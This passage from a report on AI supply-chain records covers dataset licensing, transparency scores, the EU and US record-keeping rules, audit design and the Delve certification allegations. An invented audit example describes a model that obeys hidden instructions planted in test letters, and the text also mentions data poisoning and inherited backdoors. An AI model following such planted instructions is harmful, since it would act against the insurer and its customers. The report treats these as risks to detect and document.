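These figures count chains rather than datasets, so a popular dataset counts many times. Wikipedia alone started 4,849 chains. A different licence label on an application isn't always a breach, because the application's licence may cover only its own code, while users download the model separately under the model's terms. Chae and colleagues add that courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights. The audit shows that a label further down the chain doesn't reliably indicate the terms further up, but it can't show how many applications break the law.

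The top 10% of unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of the chains that lead from an unlicensed dataset to a licensed model. ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled images, has no declared licence on Hugging Face, but 208 of the 243 models trained on it have one, and the models appear in 1,709 applications. Clarifying the rights to a few dozen popular datasets would therefore help far more than asking every small publisher to fill in a form.

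### What the largest companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 major AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public, such as where they got their training data. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

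The fall in scores is hard to interpret because the researchers made the test stricter. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and nine were unchanged. The researchers also added companies that scored poorly, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and about 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

Some companies did become more secretive, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Under the same new questions, Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon's, Anthropic's and Google's each fell by six or fewer.

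Training data remained one of the least documented subjects. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) on basic information about the model itself, which includes whether the company names any models from which its own derives. The scores are a year old and cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), so they may not match what the companies disclose about their current models.

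Releasing a model's weights doesn't ensure that it is well documented. The five companies with open-weight models scored higher on average, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

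### What goes wrong without a record

Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT licence that the copyright holders had never granted. A developer who checked only the stated licence would have found no problem. Jewitt and colleagues list Claude, Meta's LLaMA and BloombergGPT among the models trained on it. The Danish Rights Alliance forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023, but this did not affect models already trained on it.

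In a lawsuit against Anthropic over pirated books, a US court later ruled that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Because liability depended on where the copies came from, a company in a similar position needs a record of each source as well as a licence label.

A developer can discover other problems before using a model if its publisher has named the training data. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which 1,656 applications on GitHub use, has an Apache-2.0 licence. Its card names 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms that the model's label doesn't mention. Anyone can find this out in an afternoon, but most models have no named datasets to check.

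Many developers train a model on another model's answers or use another model to judge its answers, but model cards rarely disclose these influences in a standard way. Chae and colleagues call the result "hidden heritage". A buyer who doesn't know about these parent models can't check whether the new model has inherited problems already found in them, as can happen through subliminal learning.

A model's parent can also matter for political reasons. Cursor, a coding company owned by SpaceX, built its model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor told two US congressional committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. The name "Composer 2" doesn't reveal the model's origin, so a customer with a policy against Chinese models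 could follow it only if someone disclosed the parent. Customers would also need that disclosure to know that a backdoor found in Kimi K2.5 might affect them.

### Two firms and one compromised library

Suppose two firms each run 40 AI services when news breaks that LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 steal passwords. A customer asks both whether they use either version.

The first firm keeps a bill of materials for every service, including indirect dependencies. Within minutes, a search finds three services with a compromised version. Engineers spend two hours on each, confirming what is installed and replacing the service's credentials. The work takes six hours, so the firm can answer the customer the same day.

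The second firm has no lists, so its engineers must inspect all 40 services. At two hours each, this takes 80 hours, or two and a half days for four people. They find the same three services, but the attackers have had longer to use the stolen passwords. The firm could instead replace every password immediately, which is safer but might interrupt the 37 unaffected services.

The inventory saves 74 hours in this example, but it also takes time to maintain. Updating each list by hand for ten minutes a week would take about 347 hours a year in total, so the firm would need about five such alerts a year to save as much time as it spends. Generating the lists automatically with each build removes most of that work. The faster response may also be worth more than the hours saved. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, states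 that these lists reduce response times but gives no measurements.

The first firm has less of an advantage if the compromised part is a base model. It can search its lists for the model's name and hash, but some of its suppliers may not have disclosed what their models derive from. To find out whether those services are affected, it has to ask the suppliers, as the second firm does, though it at least knows which ones to ask.

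### Objections to relying on lists

Component lists can go out of date. Many LiteLLM installs used the newest version available, so a list made the day before the attack could show a safe version while the server was running a malicious one. The remedy is to pin the versions and make a new list with every build. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group includes in its list contents a timestamp and the stage at which the author made the list, which help readers judge whether it is still reliable. Hosted models are harder to track because a supplier can change them without the customer rebuilding anything.

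Suppliers also have reasons to withhold details of their data. A rival could copy a good mixture of sources, and a copyright owner could use a list of those sources in court. The G7's elements allow some compromise, since a supplier can describe how it collected the data and whether it includes personal details without publishing the data itself. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but IBM's customers are mainly other companies, which may demand more information than consumers do. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the least transparent subjects. A large customer can still make disclosure a condition of purchase, while a small one like the insurer may have to choose a different supplier or accept incomplete documentation.

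The most basic objection is that listing a component, like hashing or signing it, doesn't make it safe. The working group accepts this and says organisations must connect their lists to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

Checking a list of components against known security problems works well for software libraries, where researchers publish the names and versions of compromised releases. It works less well for models and datasets, because few of the security problems that AI developers discuss appear in the main public catalogue of software flaws. For now, a company with a complete list can quickly check whether it uses a compromised version of LiteLLM, but it may never receive a warning about a poisoned dataset.

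## Which records laws require and what auditors can verify

A supplier can often leave a model card half empty without breaking any law. The EU and three US states have started to require some records, but the EU's detailed rules for sensitive uses of AI won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Many records also give auditors no way to test whether they are true.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. High-risk uses include hiring, border control and the pricing of life and health insurance. A tool that sets health premiums would be high-risk, but one that only drafts replies to claim letters probably wouldn't be.

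The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must write technical documentation before release, keep it up to date and store it for ten years after the system goes on the market. The documentation covers where the training data came from, how the provider selected and labelled it, and which pre-trained models from other companies went into the system. It must also describe the security measures and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

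These duties were to start on 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The documentation rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

| Record | Who must keep it | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation for listed uses, such as hiring and insurance pricing | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
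| Technical documentation for AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2028 |
| Technical documentation for general-purpose models | Model providers, with an exemption for many open models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Public summary of training content | All providers of general-purpose models | Same dates as the row above |

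A high-risk system that is already on the market when its rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same type without the new documentation. This spares companies from reconstructing old records, but gives them a reason to release early and put off major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

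Providers of general-purpose models must give their technical documentation to the authorities on request. The documentation includes the type and origin of the training data and the methods used to clean it. Companies that build on the model receive a separate, shorter set of information. Fine-tuning the base model doesn't make the insurer its provider, because the fine-tuning falls below the threshold in the European Commission's guidelines, which is about a third of the computing power used to train the original.

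The public summary follows a template the Commission published in July 2025. It lists the main datasets and, for web pages the provider scraped, the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The domain list helps a newspaper find out whether a provider copied its site. It is much less useful for tracing poisoned data, because an attacker could put 250 documents on a domain too small to make the list.

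### Component lists under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must draw up a machine-readable SBOM for each product and give it to the authorities on request, though they don't have to publish it. The insurer doesn't need an SBOM for an assistant it only uses internally, but it would need one if it sold the assistant to other insurers as a program to install.

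The SBOM only has to cover top-level dependencies, the packages a product uses directly. Some developers hit by the LiteLLM attack had LiteLLM only as an indirect dependency, so an SBOM that met the legal minimum could have left it out. The act also defines the SBOM in terms of software components, without mentioning model weights or datasets.

Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk AI system that meets the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The manufacturer still has to write the AI Act's technical documentation.

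### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of the most powerful models. The laws' main duties fall on the largest developers, which in California and New York are those with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must keep the full text for five years.

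The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires a published framework but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect the same day and adds the most demanding duty of the three, an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, which no other state requires, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

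These laws focus on how companies manage severe risks. They don't require anything like the EU's technical documentation for an ordinary hiring tool, and a developer could comply with California's law without publishing a list of its software dependencies.

US federal rules on software component lists (SBOMs) vary by industry. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes a binding rule for medical devices with software that could face cyberattacks. Manufacturers must submit an SBOM when they apply for approval, and regulators may refuse to consider an application with a poor one. For connected cars, the Commerce Department dropped a plan to make companies file SBOMs after they objected that the information was sensitive. Companies now certify that they have checked their supply chain and keep the evidence in case the department asks for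 it. In January 2026, the White House budget office also stopped requiring government agencies to collect security self-attestations from software suppliers, and left agencies to decide according to risk.

### Voluntary codes

The UK government's code of practice uses the word "shall" for its requirements, but they bind only organisations that adopt it. Some are more useful for investigating an attack than the legal duties. Developers must publish hashes of the model components they release and keep an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts. Organisations must repeat the evaluations of any released model they intend to use, instead of relying on the maker's results. The code recommends but does not require a log of changes to system prompts, although an altered prompt can change a model's behaviour as much as an altered file.

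The G7's list of minimum elements is also voluntary. Morgan Lewis expects such guidance to gain force through contracts, insurance questionnaires and procurement rules. An insurer that makes the UK code a condition of purchase can enforce it against the supplier, whether or not a regulator would.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Providers can use it to show how they meet their legal duties, but the European Union notes that following a code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

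### What makes a record fit for audit

A record made by the training platform during a run is better evidence of which dataset version went into a model than an answer an engineer writes for an auditor six months later. The engineer may remember wrongly or describe what the company's policy required instead of what happened. The company can also have an outside service timestamp the hash of the platform's record, which proves that the record existed by that date.

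Records also sometimes need correcting, and an auditor should be able to see the original entry, the new one, who made the change, and why. If the company overwrites a mistake, nobody can tell an honest correction from a cover-up. Each entry therefore needs a version number and the name of the person or system that made it. "The AI team" is too vague, because the auditor can't tell whom to ask about what was checked.

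The people whose work a record describes shouldn't be able to alter it. A company can send each entry to storage that its engineers can add to but not edit, and sign it with a key they can't use. Neither measure shows that the entry was true when it was written.

Finally, the record must identify the released files by hash, because a test report for "ClaimDraft 5" could refer to any of a dozen versions the engineers tried before release.

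### A sample record and its audit

This is a shortened record for an invented release of the insurer's model. The full version would contain the complete hashes.

| Field | Entry | Supporting evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | ClaimDraft 5.0, 16 November 2026, nine files | Signed list of file hashes, timestamped by an outside service |
| Base model | Named model at a recorded version, downloaded on 3 September | Hash and download log |
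| Insurer's data | 14,000 claim letters with customers' names removed, frozen on 1 October | Dataset hash and removal script |
| Purchased data | 4,000 sample letters, all written by people | Supplier's signed statement |
| Training | Run 212, 9 October | Log signed by the training platform |
| Security test | Obeyed hidden instructions in 4 of 250 test letters, 2 November | Test letters, replies, settings and hashes of the files tested |
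| Approval | Named head of claims software, 16 November | Signed approval listing the nine hashes |

The auditor first checks the claim that the insurer is running the files it approved. She copies the nine files from each of the insurer's 12 servers to her own computer and hashes them there, because a compromised server could report false hashes. The hashes all match the timestamped list, so the claim holds for the day of her visit.

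She then tests whether the insurer removed customers' names from its letters. She checks the frozen dataset against its hash, reads 300 of the 14,000 letters chosen at random, and finds no names. If 1% of the letters still contained a name, the chance of drawing none of those letters would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 140 letters contain a name. She would have to read the whole set to say that none do.

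The auditor can't reproduce the security test result. She runs the same 250 letters through the released model, using the recorded settings, and it obeys the hidden instructions in 19 of them instead of four. The results differ because an engineer edited the chat template on 10 November and nobody repeated the test, so the template's hash in the test report doesn't match the released file. The original result was accurate only for the earlier version. Without the hashes, the auditor would have seen the difference but might have blamed chance or her own equipment.

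The auditor can't verify that people wrote all the purchased letters. The supplier's signature is genuine, and the letters match the hash the insurer recorded on delivery. But a contractor could have used a language model without telling the supplier, and she can't tell from a fluent letter who wrote it. Programs that try to detect machine-written text make too many mistakes to settle the question. The claim matters because a model trained on another model's text can pick up that model's hidden traits.

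Drafts, editing histories and interviews with contractors might help, but the supplier controls access to them and the insurer's contract gives the auditor no right to that access. She should list the claim as unverified in her report and explain why. If she passed it because the paperwork was complete, a reader would mistake the supplier's word for her own finding.

### The allegations against Delve

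LiteLLM obtained security certifications through Delve, a start-up that sells software to help companies prove they meet security standards. In March 2026, days before the attack on LiteLLM, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) accused the start-up of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions that auditors approved without checking. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) attributes the pseudonymous articles to one former client, while Corporate Compliance Insights attributes them to a group of former customers.

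The accusations concern SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. A SOC 2 report contains an independent auditor's opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. Companies can obtain an ISO 27001 certificate for meeting an international standard for managing information security.

According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the accusers, citing a leaked internal spreadsheet, claimed that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, including their grammatical errors. They also alleged that the auditor had put test procedures and conclusions into draft reports before clients submitted any evidence. The second allegation would be much more serious than similar wording, which is weak evidence on its own because auditors reuse standard text. Conclusions written before the evidence arrived could not have come from checking it.

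Delve denies the allegations. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve said independent auditors issue the reports and that what the accusers called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. Co-founder Karun Kaushik compared the company to tax preparation software and said it had never signed an audit report, according to Infinity Compliance. On 3 April the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" that used fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. They blamed a malicious actor who they said had posed as a customer.

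UDLAP Observatorio Global, summarising a TechCrunch article, reports that Delve removed substandard audit firms from its network and offered customers free new audits. Kaushik also conceded that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. These steps are consistent with weak auditing, but they don't establish that Delve faked anything. Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, parted ways with it in early April.

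The breach at Mercor has brought the dispute to court. HR Dive counted at least four class actions against Mercor in federal court in California that month. At least one targets Mercor alone, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Another lawsuit also names Delve and LiteLLM's maker, BerriAI, as defendants. These complaints are allegations, and coverage from that spring reports no ruling on whether Delve's certificates were false.

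It is also unclear whether a proper audit would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. An auditor who examined the build pipeline might have objected that the security scanner could read the publishing token, but many SOC 2 audits might not have been that detailed. After the attack, LiteLLM announced it would get new certifications through Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and choose an independent auditor itself, according to TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*.

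If the allegations are true, a buyer could have found warning signs by reading the reports. A buyer can compare the dates of the tests with the date of the conclusions and check whether the report describes systems the supplier doesn't have. It can also ask the auditor which samples it drew and what exceptions it found. Lazzarotti, a lawyer at Jackson Lewis, argues that companies shouldn't treat a supplier's SOC 2 report as a formality. IANS Research warns that companies relying on a flawed certificate may bear the legal consequences.

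Accounting firms check each other's work through peer review. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the US accountants' institute has given reviewers guidance on risks in SOC 2 audits. These reviews may eventually catch a careless firm, but a buyer has to decide whether to trust a particular report before that happens.

### Who chooses the auditor

The company under audit usually pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Illinois's annual audits could have the same problem, and their value will also depend on what the auditors are allowed to inspect. An auditor who sees only the published framework can confirm that it exists, while one with access to training logs, servers and staff can run tests like those on ClaimDraft 5.

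In some cases the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can avoid the conflict of interest. When a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the 2026 amendments let the office order the company to keep documents and give access to the system. The office can also appoint outside auditors itself. It can fine companies that supply false information and charge those that won't cooperate daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily turnover. These powers look stronger than a yearly audit by a firm the company chooses, but the office has limited staff and can't examine every system.

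### Small developers and open-source projects

In the EU, smaller companies, those with fewer than 750 employees and turnover of up to €150 million, can generally use a simplified form for a high-risk system's technical documentation, once the Commission has produced it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that this route leaves many of the underlying requirements in place. Smaller companies also face lower maximum fines. For most breaches of the record-keeping rules, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for smaller companies it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €100 million would therefore risk €3 million instead of €15 million.

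Open-source developers have broader exemptions. Someone who publishes a free, open-source library doesn't have to sign an agreement to help the provider of a high-risk system with its documentation. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts open-source software that its developers supply non-commercially, and has lighter rules for foundations that support such projects. Publishers of open general-purpose models don't have to write the AI Act's technical documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk, as the act defines it. They still have to publish the summary of training content.

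These exemptions are reasonable, because a volunteer who gives away code can't be expected to answer to every company that uses it. But they leave users to check the code themselves. If the insurer built a high-risk system with an exempt library, the insurer would have to investigate the library.

The exemption from written agreements doesn't cover general-purpose models, even open ones. Read literally, the rule requires a company that puts a downloaded open general-purpose model into a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the model's publisher. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule. It is hard to see how a company could get such an agreement from an anonymous account on Hugging Face, so it would be safer choosing a model from a publisher it can contact.

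### Does paperwork displace security work?

Critics of these requirements argue that filling out forms takes time small teams could spend fixing weaknesses. Suppose two maintainers have ten hours a week between them for security, or 520 a year. If 20 customers each send a questionnaire that takes five hours, the maintainers lose 100 hours, almost a fifth of their security time. The European Union accepted part of this argument when it postponed its high-risk rules, saying the burden had been heavier than expected.

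The LiteLLM case fits the criticism, since LiteLLM held security certifications while its build pipeline exposed a long-lived publishing token. But the case doesn't show that compliance work caused the weakness. The developers might have left the token there anyway, and none of the published accounts compares security at similar companies with and without these duties.

The objection is also stronger for some records than for others. An inventory, a list of file hashes or a log of who changed a dataset helps engineers respond to an attack, and software can produce most of these records during each build. A long description of the company's commitment to security takes hours to write and gives an auditor almost nothing to test. Regulators and customers could reduce the burden by asking for the first kind of record and all accepting the same copy, so the two maintainers would not have to answer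 20 different questionnaires.
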